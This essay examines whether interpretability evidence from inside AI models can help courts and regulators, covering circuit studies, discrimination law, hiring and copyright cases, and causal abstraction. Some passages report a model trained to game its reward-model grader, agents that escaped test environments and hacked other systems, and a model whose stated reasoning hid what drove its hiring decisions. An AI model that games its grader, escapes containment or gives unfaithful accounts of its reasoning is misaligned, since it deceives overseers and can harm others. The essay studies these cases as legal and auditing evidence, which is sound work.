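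This is the best reply to Mahale, because it suggests that two experts can draw different diagrams of the same mechanism. Mahale anticipated it and compared how the circuits performed on individual sentences. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong 60.3% of the time. Two circuits that each got a random 70% of sentences right would match in this way on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits. Mahale concludes that they can't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

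The conclusion seems too strong. A third of the circuits have only 10 connections, the smallest size, and circuits of that size got about half the sentences right. If the test is a choice between two names, that is no better than guessing, and two circuits answering at random will not agree more often than chance. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so a low kappa for them mostly shows that their few mistakes were on different sentences.

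The search methods differed too. Makou and colleagues tested one of the fast methods from the family that Mahale used. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the fast method's circuits kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from their own slower method kept 79–99%. GPT-2 small is smaller than that, so the comparison may not hold exactly for it.

Mahale's experiment is therefore better evidence about what analysts might report with current tools than about how many mechanisms the model contains. Disagreement between reports is still a serious problem for a court, which has to rely on them. A judge could admit evidence about a circuit only if the circuit performs nearly as well as the full model. But this rule would favour large circuits, and the largest ones in the experiment agreed with each other no more than random circuits would.

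### Does anyone need to know the layer?

Applicants want to know which data counted against them and, in Europe, how much weight it had. The two analysts who found different debt components would give the applicant the same answer. None of the legal questions set out earlier is about whether a decision arose in the early or late layers of a network. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic, but Mahale chose to express this as a layer and a size. To that extent, the 73.2% flip rate exaggerates the legal problem.

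Mahale's statements for affected persons are closer to what the law requires, since they begin with the part of the input that mattered most, but they were also unstable. In the simplest version, which had two possible answers, 39.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with the 50% that an even split between the answers would have produced. In a version with four possible answers, 66.0% disagreed. These figures are more worrying than the disagreement about layers. But an outside tester can often check which part of an input matters, so a court needs a circuit least for this question.

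The location of a component matters more when an expert claims that it does something unlawful, such as estimating ethnic origin from an address. A second expert would then have to find the estimate and show that changing it alters the score, but wouldn't have to reproduce the first expert's list of connections. Mahale didn't test such narrow claims. Makou and colleagues came closer when they copied internal values between runs with common and rare words and found them interchangeable, even though the circuits looked different. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) recommends that researchers state exactly which circuit they are reporting and the level at which they compare it with another. In a lawsuit, the legal claim should determine that level.

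### What an American judge would ask

American law doesn't require experts to agree. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the scientific evidence was in dispute. The Supreme Court listed several questions that a federal judge may use to decide whether scientific testimony is reliable enough to admit. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other technical experts. The list is flexible, so an expert can fall short on one question and still testify.

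| Question from *Daubert* | Position for circuits |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method, and have they done so? | Yes, if they have access to the model |
| Has the method gone through peer review? | Yes, but so have conflicting accounts of the same behaviour |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | Researchers can measure it in tiny networks with a known circuit, but not yet in a commercial model |
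| Do standards control how experts use it? | There are only proposals |
| Do scientists in the field generally accept it? | Ablation and patching are common tools, but there is no agreed way to get from them to a circuit |

The flip rate is not an error rate, because the network with two debt components shows that "early" and "late" can each be partly right. If only one of Mahale's nine statements could be true, at least 58.9% of the analyses would be wrong, because no statement accounts for more than 41.1% of them. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need commercial-scale networks in which they already knew the answer.

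The question about standards is also hard to answer. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two tested their circuits the same way. Barez and colleagues say the field's standards are still evolving and propose a common framework for evaluating its claims.

A judge might reasonably allow an expert to testify that she switched off a component and a loan refusal became an approval, since the other side can repeat that experiment. The judge could still exclude her claim that "this is the circuit that refuses loans", because it depends on many choices that another analyst could have made differently.

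Mahale's standard is stricter, since an audit is worthwhile only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. This seems excessive for a trial, because the committee note to the 2000 version of Rule 702 allows for experts who rely on competing methods, and the other side can question them about their choices. An authority that receives an Annex IV file usually has no opposing expert to question those choices, so the stricter standard makes more sense there.

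### Auditing the auditors

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two studies that both passed peer review but gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third study later found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

To catch such problems earlier, Lan and colleagues want researchers to build a public platform for small results that rarely become papers, such as failed replications and criticisms of a single graph. Researchers would use these to debate and revise guidelines for auditors. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn people who rely on the claim if any of those turned out to be wrong.

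Existing guidelines are fairly basic. Auditors should check that researchers tested random or complete sets of examples instead of picking favourable ones. They should also run the method on a meaningless baseline, such as a network with scrambled weights, to check that it doesn't produce a convincing explanation there too.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with a made-up study of a model that spots signs of a heart attack in short descriptions of patients. The auditors first define the behaviour precisely and record the exact version of the model, the code and the data. They read some of the altered descriptions to see whether they still sound natural, and check that the alterations make the model miss urgent cases. Then they repeat the experiments to see whether the effects appear in the components named in the study.

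An audit like this would catch careless work, but many of Mahale's 7,561 analyses could probably pass it, because every setting came from published work. An expert could also still try hundreds of settings and present the circuit that suits her client, much as Bob could choose a convenient counterfactual, so the auditors would have to see every analysis she ran.

Lan and colleagues say that nobody should rely on their audit system until people have tested it in practice, and they have not yet recruited the users it needs. In the meantime, a court could ask the two experts to agree on the question, the settings and the required performance before either of them examines the model. Mahale's registered plan shows this is possible, at least for a small model.

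## Whether looking inside reveals facts that outside tests miss

Even if the two experts agree about what happens inside the bank's network, their work is expensive, and the judge may wonder whether she could have learned the same thing from an ordinary test of inputs and outputs. That depends on what she has to decide. A discrimination claim, a copyright claim and an inquiry into a dangerous incident require different facts, and some of those facts are much easier to establish from outside than others.

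### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from treating people worse "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) concerned three workers whose employers had allegedly fired them for being gay or transgender. The court held that "because of" includes the traditional but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test, a judge should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

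An outcome can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both may have caused the collision. An employer therefore can't avoid liability by naming another factor that contributed to the decision.

The but-for test comes close to describing a behavioural test, in which a tester changes a person's sex and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose a recruitment model deducts 2 points from women's scores and invites everyone who scores at least 10 to an interview. A woman who scores 9 after the deduction would have scored 11 as a man, so her sex is a but-for cause of the rejection. A woman who scores 7 would have scored 9 as a man and would still have been rejected. Her sex is not a but-for cause, but she may still have a claim, because since 1991 a claimant under Title VII can also win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor". A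 tester who sees only invitations and rejections would miss the deduction in her case, but one who sees the scores would find it without looking inside the model.

The test is less simple than it sounds, because someone has to decide what to keep the same. *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, 2022) gives the example of an employer who fires a man for being gay.

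| Person compared with the gay man | What stays the same | Would the employer have fired this person? |
|---|---|---|
| A straight woman | Attraction to men | No |
| A lesbian | Being gay | Yes |

The majority in *Bostock* made the first comparison and found that sex was a cause. The employers wanted the second, which suggests that sex wasn't a cause. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the but-for test can't define discrimination, because a court can't choose the comparison without already having a view of how employers should treat people. They want courts to decide first whether a policy is discriminatory, and then whether it caused the harm.

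Experiments inside a model don't avoid this choice, since an expert who overwrites a component that represents sex has to pick a replacement value.

### When the file doesn't mention the characteristic

A tester can't switch "female" to "male" in a file that doesn't record sex. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) discusses how lenders deal with this. American lawyers distinguish disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group under a rule that looks neutral, from disparate treatment, meaning the use of a protected characteristic, or a proxy for it, to make decisions. Lenders have established ways to measure disparate impact. Proxies are harder, and lenders often sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists without clear guidance from regulators on where to draw the lines.

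Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test for a single entry, such as an applicant's street. It flags the entry as a proxy if, for some value or range of values, the share of people who belong to a protected group reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times more common a value must be among members of the group than among everyone else before the test flags it. With B set at 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants. For a group that makes up 3%, T is 0.57 / 1.54, or about 37%, so the test would flag a street where 40% of applicants belong to that group. If a lender used a 95% threshold for both groups, a value would have to be about 614 times more common in the smaller group before the test flagged it.

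This is purely an outside test, because nobody runs the model. It may flag a street that the model ignores. It also covers only what the legal and technical literature calls simple proxies, but several harmless-looking entries can together reveal a characteristic that none reveals alone. A file with 300 entries contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical.

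An expert with access to the network can search for an internal estimate of ethnic origin without guessing which entries produce it. The lender's network is a simple case because it estimates ethnic origin from an address. The reason to look inside would be stronger if thirty entries contributed to the estimate.

Neither inspecting a model's internals nor testing it from outside establishes a person's motive. Disparate treatment under Title VII has to be intentional. According to the majority in *Bostock*, an employer who deliberately sets a rule that makes hiring depend on sex breaks the law even without knowing the sex of any applicant. But an employer who buys a model that has learned to infer sex may not have intended hiring to depend on it, and a component that computes an applicant's sex is not evidence that anybody wanted it there. To find out what the employer's managers knew, a court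 needs emails, test reports and witnesses.

### An experiment with job applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used evidence from inside the models and from outside tests on the same decisions. They gave language models real résumés from the IT sector and asked whether to interview each candidate. The versions of a résumé differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder about discrimination law.

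In a simple setting, these instructions kept the differences between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%.

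The bias consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The direction of the bias would be no defence for an employer, because Title VII protects individuals of any race and either sex. The bias remained about as large when the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's company description, which suggests that the models were not mainly responding to those phrases.

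Asking the models to explain themselves didn't help. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed the problem, though she could have found it quickly by swapping the names in a realistic prompt.

The internal part of the study came next. Karvonen and Marks compared the average lists of numbers inside a model for texts about different groups and treated the difference as a direction, such as one running from "female" to "male". While the model was reading a résumé, they moved its internal state to the midpoint of that direction:

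v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In this formula, v is the list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u is the text's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Suppose texts about women average −2 and texts about men average 4, so the midpoint is 1. A candidate at 3.5 moves down by 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 to reach 1, and every other candidate also ends up at 1. The researchers did this for race and sex, in every layer and at every word.

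The bias remaining after the edits was typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edits caused a fairly small drop in scores on a general knowledge test. Two of the models lost less than half a percentage point, and two versions of Google's Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers could edit only open models, whose internal values are public, so they had only outside test results for the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

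The proof that the models treated candidates differently came from swapping names, not from the internal directions. The internal work reduced the bias, which an employer would welcome, but a rejected candidate who wanted to sue would already have had the evidence she needed from the name swaps.

Another part of the experiment gives more support to looking inside. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a university's alumni network, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse. An outside test can't easily show why, since universities differ in prestige and academic focus as well as in who attends them. But when the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had derived from other texts, most of the gap disappeared. Karvonen and Marks accept that they can't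 isolate race as the only reason, but call this result their best evidence that the models were inferring it. A court deciding whether "Morehouse" served as a proxy for race could not get this evidence from swapping universities alone.

### Fifteen thousand applicants and no ages

The best-known American lawsuit about AI in hiring has little to do with the circuits inside a model. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He claims that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

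That claim is about disparate impact, so the claimants don't have to prove a motive. They must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If it rated 45% of younger applicants "good" or better and only 30% of older ones, that gap would help the claimants show a disparity, however the model produced the ratings.

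The claimants have won several procedural rulings since then. According to Law360's page tracking *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims under California law. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the age-based disparate impact claims.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't contain ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Workday. Finally, Workday says applicants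 reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

These are a defendant's arguments, and Judge Lin will hear them on 9 March 2027. The comparison of employers is rather crude, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The other two points are more serious, but an expert in interpretability couldn't answer them. The claimants need logs to show who received a score, and they need applicants' ages, or a good way to estimate them, to show a disparity. Cen and colleagues cite the case as a current example of the barriers claimants face in getting evidence.

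A finding about the model's internals might later help the claimants show causation. If the tool turned out to estimate age from graduation dates and mark people down for it, Workday could hardly blame differences in skill for their lower scores. But the claimants could also test that by changing the dates, if Workday gave them access to the tool.

### Does the model contain the song?

In November 2025 two European courts gave opposite answers on whether a model contained protected works. The Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. In response to simple requests, ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely word for word. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It concluded that the models themselves contained the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction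 under copyright law.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge disagreed because, according to the expert evidence, the trained model did not store them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over watermarks that appeared in some generated images. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point, and the Munich judgment was also open to appeal.

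The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, but the evidence differed too. The Munich judges had seen the model output the lyrics. In London, Getty dropped its claim about copied outputs before the end of the trial, and the judge relied on experts who described how such models learn. Nobody in either case located where in a network a song or a photograph would be stored.

Research from the same year suggests that general descriptions of how models learn won't settle such disputes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this through each book, starting a new passage every ten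 characters, which produced about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will produce all 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token, a figure a model rarely reaches with a text it hasn't memorised.

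Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Because the answer varies with the model and the book, a court should ask whether a specific model contains a specific book, rather than whether "language models" contain books. These results are a problem for developers who claim that models hold only statistical patterns, and also for authors who want to sue as one large class.

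The method uses only the model's outputs, but these must include the probability of each token, which users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see. It can show that a text is in the model without showing where it is stored.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that extracting material from a model doesn't establish that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. It argues that the person who writes the prompt contributes a lot to the result. Cooper and colleagues got passages of *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from the book, and Getty obtained its watermarks by imitating the grammar and structure of its own captions. Researchers have also reconstructed pictures from brain scans, and nobody thinks that the brain therefore contains a legal copy. Haviv and colleagues would instead judge whether the outputs reproduce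 the parts of a work that copyright protects.

The point about prompts is fair for a method that supplies 50 tokens to get 50 back. It is much weaker for the Harry Potter novel, because a user who types half a sentence to get the whole book has supplied little of the text. Simple requests were also enough to obtain the text in the Munich case.

Internal evidence might matter if a model had stored a text that no prompt could extract. Cooper and colleagues think such a text could still be a copy in the technical sense of American law. Haviv and colleagues argue that it is not a copy, comparing it to an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. A court would have reason to search for hidden texts only if Cooper and colleagues are right, and even then it probably couldn't find them. As Haviv and colleagues point out, researchers infer memorisation from what they can extract and don't observe it directly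 in the weights.

A more ordinary problem is that a filter can stop a chatbot from printing song lyrics without changing the underlying model. A tester who can only chat would see refusals. An expert could avoid this problem by running the model without the filter, which requires access to the model but not interpretability.

### Why a system did something dangerous

After a dangerous incident, investigators often know what the system did and want to know why. Anthropic tested how well outsiders can answer this kind of question in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025). The researchers trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit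 some of these flaws, and it acquired a general aim of pleasing its grader, exploiting other flaws that it had only read about.

Four teams who knew none of this then looked for anything worrying in the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not discover the aim.

This result is often cited as a success for interpretability, and it partly was. But the three successful teams also used behavioural tests and had the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. There were only four teams, and every team with access to the model's internals also had the training data, so nobody can tell how much the internals contributed. The more useful lesson for an authority may be that it should ask for the training data too.

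Developers already use internal evidence for this kind of work. Anthropic's researchers used the method mentioned earlier, which translates internal states into words, when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. But Anthropic chose the audit's questions and tools, so a regulator would want someone independent to repeat the important findings.

The European Commission may soon have to decide what to request. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

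Documents, network logs and interviews with engineers can answer most of that. But suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's server during a security exercise. It may have treated the server as part of the exercise, or registered that the server was real and carried on. The log could contain the same commands in both cases. A regulator might accept clearer labelling of test environments as a remedy in the first case, but would be much more worried by the second. The agent's written reasoning, if it exists and is faithful, might show which happened. Otherwise, investigators would have to repeat the incident with different clues about whether the server was real, or examine the model's internal states.

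### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Finding a fact in a model's internal states doesn't show that the fact influenced what the model did. As evidence, Konrad and colleagues cite the 53-point gap in a clinical model reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Basu, Patel and colleagues gave two language models 400 short messages about patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of the messages described a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, recognised only 65 of the 144 (45.1%) in its answers.

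The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. The probe distinguished hazards from harmless messages with a score of 98.2%. The 53 points are the difference between this score and 45.1%.

The two figures measure different things. The first is sensitivity, the share of hazards that the model flagged. The second is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen harmless message. Suppose a detector gives four hazards scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5, and four harmless messages scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every hazard outscores every harmless message, so the AUROC is 100%. But if the detector flags only messages that score 7 or above, its sensitivity is 50%. The same detector then shows a "gap" of 50 points, only because its cut-off is too high.

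The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers searched the model's answers for warnings. Their keyword search missed some, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the sensitivity to 72.9%, which would reduce the gap to about 25 points.

The probe may also have reached 98.2% partly by detecting writing style rather than danger. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that recognised only whether a doctor had made up the message would therefore achieve an AUROC of about 83%.

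The attempts to correct the model are more informative than the gap. Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards. Raising the 20 most relevant to their typical level in cases the model had got right changed none of its answers. Another method shifted the model's internal state towards its typical state in those successful cases. At the highest setting, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. In the other model, Steerling-8B, changing concepts related to hazards worked no better than changing random ones.

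Karvonen and Marks changed decisions from inside much more successfully, perhaps because they edited every layer, while Basu and colleagues changed their features in only one. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers made up for the change. If so, their experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the features either. Other parts of the network may have supplied the same information, like the backup heads in the circuit for Mary and John.

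Both possibilities matter for the lender accused of estimating ethnic origin. If the claimant's expert trains a probe that can read applicants' origin from the network's internal values, she has shown that the network contains this information, as expected when the file includes an address. To show that the lender used it, she must also change the estimate inside the network and find that the score changes. If the score stays the same, the lender's lawyers will call that proof of innocence. She would be right to reply that she changed the estimate in only one place and that the network may hold it in others.

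## Whether a circuit can be restated as an answer a person can use

An expert who has traced a refusal through a network still has to explain it to the applicant. The CJEU has ruled out complex formulas and accounts of every step as explanations, so she can't just hand over a diagram of several hundred features. She has to reduce the diagram to a short statement in ordinary words and then show that the statement still describes what the network did.

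Causal abstraction is the most developed method for restating a circuit as an answer a person can use. Researchers first write a simple rule that a person can understand, then test whether the network works that way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, presents it as a common mathematical framework for activation patching, circuit analysis and many other methods. The paper argues that claims about networks can meet a stricter standard of proof than claims about brains or economies, because researchers can measure and change every internal value exactly.

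### Testing a rule by swapping values

Suppose the made-up bank replaces its formula with a network and adds a condition, so that it now also refuses anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan. The bank would like to describe the network with this rule:

- S is true if the score is at least 10.
- N is true if the applicant has never defaulted.
- The bank approves the loan if S and N are both true.

The network's decisions match the rule's on every application tested, but that doesn't show that the network computes S and N to reach them. To test this, an expert picks a part of the network that might hold S and uses activation patching to replace its value with the one from another applicant's run. She then replaces S in the rule with that applicant's S and compares the network's decision with the rule's.

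The applicant earns 30, owes 8 and has never defaulted, so S is false and N is true.

| Whose S the expert copies | Their score | Their own result | Their S | What the rule predicts for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30, debt 4, no default | 11 | Approved | True | Approved |
| Income 20, debt 3, no default | 7 | Refused | False | Refused |
| Income 40, debt 6, one default | 14 | Refused | True | Approved |
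| Income 50, debt 12, no default | 13 | Approved | True | Approved |

The customer with the default provides a better test than the first two because the bank refused both that customer and the applicant, yet under the rule the swap should produce an approval. If the part held the network's final decision instead of S, the swap would only replace one refusal with another. The last customer, who owes 12, helps rule out the possibility that the part holds "debt is at most 5". If it did, copying it from that customer would leave the refusal in place.

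Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps in which the network and the rule agree, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. If the two agree in 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 0.90.

A network may spread S over many neurons that also hold other information. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1 for the applicant, and 6 and 6 for the customer with the default. Their sum carries S and their difference carries N. Copying only the first neuron's value from the customer would change both the sum and the difference. To replace only S, the expert should combine the customer's sum, 12, with the applicant's difference, 2, which gives the neurons new values of 7 and 5. In a real network nobody knows the right combination in advance, so a training process adjusts it until the results of the swaps match the rule as often as possible.

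### A price range in place of a legal threshold

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told the model to answer yes if an item's cost was between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca is long out of date, but the task resembles many legal rules, such as an age limit or a lender's minimum and maximum loan.

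Alpaca answered the task correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four rules, each of which would solve it perfectly, so correct answers alone could not show which rule the model followed.

| Rule | What the model would work out on the way | Best swap accuracy | Accuracy with a random alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
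| Both limits | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range, to compare with the price | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Whole range | The two limits as a single item | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

For example, a price of $1.50 is too low for a range of $2 to $7, and a price of $9 is too high for a range of $3 to $8, so Alpaca should answer no to both. But $9 is above its lower limit, so copying that fact into the first question should change the answer to yes. Swaps of this kind usually had this effect. The first two rules did far better than a random alignment, while the other two did only slightly better. The first two are also compatible, since checking both limits includes checking the lower one.

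A rule can fit the examples that researchers used to find it and fail on others. To check for this, Wu and colleagues found an alignment for the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it, unchanged, on $2.51 to $5.51. The swap accuracy was 0.94 for the first range and 0.95 for the second. In separate tests of the rule with both limits, accuracy was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no.

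Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong. The accuracy for both limits was 0.71 on these, compared with 0.88 on questions the model got right. They reasonably take this as a sign that the model used much the same mechanism in both cases. The result is less reassuring for a court, because the rule described the model less well when the model was wrong, and the people most likely to demand an explanation are those who think it was wrong.

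Researchers can also use the method only to test rules they have thought of. A failed search doesn't prove that the network lacks a variable, since the network may hold it in a form the search can't detect. If a bank's expert looked for an estimate of ethnic origin and found none, the bank would have some evidence in its favour, but not proof.

Other researchers have since tried to automate more of the search, and some have questioned what a successful swap shows. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap changes the output as expected but through a route the model doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and others disputed their argument in a published reply.

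### An alignment that fits any rule

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In the Alpaca study, an alignment could combine neurons only by weighted sums, like the sum and difference of the two neurons in the bank's network. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require weighted sums, so Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the expert may use any reversible transformation, however complicated.

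Sutter and colleagues proved that she can then align any rule that solves a task with any network that solves it, and that every swap will come out as the rule predicts. The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal values, and that at each layer every possible output has some internal value that leads to it. They think these assumptions roughly hold for real language models, though there are exceptions.

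The trick resembles a lookup table. If the network's internal values identify the input, a complicated enough transformation can assign each application whatever value of S the rule requires. After a swap, it can convert the result into an internal state that happens to produce the predicted decision. The rule then seems to describe the network even though the expert built it into the transformation.

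This would be a serious problem for the two lenders that penalise the same street, one because of past defaults and the other because of estimated ethnic origin. If the assumptions hold, an expert with unlimited freedom could align the innocent lender's network with the ethnic-origin rule, and the guilty lender's expert could just as easily align its network with the rule about past defaults.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. Their task was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and their rule had a single internal variable, which recorded which name the sentence repeated. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. Flexible alignments reached a swap accuracy of 100% even on untrained models, which contain random numbers and have not learned any rule.

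There are three replies, and the first two draw heavily on work by Sutter and colleagues. The first is to test the alignment on examples that differ from those used to find it. In their experiment, the flexible alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new. A lookup table can't handle applications that aren't in it, but a less extreme alignment might still generalise for the wrong reasons.

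Researchers can also restrict alignments to weighted sums. On the largest model, these simpler alignments improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only after full training. A method that detects something the model has learned should behave this way, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify this intuition. There is also strong evidence that networks hold some concepts in more complicated forms, which an expert limited to weighted sums could miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide case by case which alignments to allow.

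The third reply is that careful researchers already check for this. Wu and colleagues also ran their search on an untrained model. The best alignment they found reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%), and it fell to 0% in all their generalisation tests. The theorem is therefore a good reason to reject an expert who reports only a high swap accuracy, but a much weaker objection to one who used a simple alignment, tested it on new applicants and showed that the same search fails on an untrained network.

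### What legal experts made of a refusal

Even a rule that passes these tests may not help the person who receives it. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions to judge explanations of a loan refusal. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six experts, mostly academics, for about half an hour each.

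The experts played the in-house legal adviser of a fictional bank. The bank's model, trained on German credit data, was right about 81.5% of the time, and the bank refused customers whose predicted risk was too high. Each expert received general information about the model, one explanation of how it worked overall, and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The table gives an equivalent for the fictional bank, without its rule about defaults.

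| Method | Equivalent for the made-up bank | What the experts thought |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP (nine experts) | "On average, income affects scores more than debt does" | Hard to understand, and no help to a customer because it left out the customer's own case |
| Local SHAP (eight) | "Compared with the average applicant, you lost 5 points on income and 2 on debt" | Confusing charts, mixed views on whether it helps customers contest a refusal, and inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful |
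| DiCE (six) | "You would have got the loan with a debt of 5 or an income of 36" | Useful for contesting a refusal, according to a small majority, but inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair |
| LORE (four) | "Refused because income is at most 30 and debt is over 5. With a debt of 5 or less, approved" | Anything from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible" |

Many of the experts wanted plain text beside or instead of the charts. They also found that the explanations lacked details of the customer's own case and the reasons behind the decision. In the interviews, two argued strongly that an explanation should include a justification. One thought that the DiCE explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. State and colleagues concluded that they could not call any of the methods compliant with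 the GDPR.

Half of the cases showed a customer whom the model had wrongly classed as high-risk, but this made no clear difference to the experts' answers. That is not very surprising, because they were judging whether the explanation was good enough, and a customer needs a good explanation whether or not the model is right.

The study is small, and State and colleagues don't claim that its results generalize. Lawyers in the study also had to guess what an average customer would understand. Sovrano and colleagues point out that the law often allows an explanation to address a category such as the "average" customer without having to suit each individual. One of the interviewed experts doubted that an average user exists. Another suggested giving people a short explanation first and letting them click for more, which seems a sensible way to handle the disagreement. Later work involving State,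 *how should an explanation be*, similarly treats explaining and justifying a decision as a process with several rounds.

The most important detail for circuits is that State and colleagues told the experts the bank's explanations were true to the model. Because of this deliberate simplification, the experts never had to ask whether the bank's account was accurate, which is the question that evidence from inside a network is best suited to answer.

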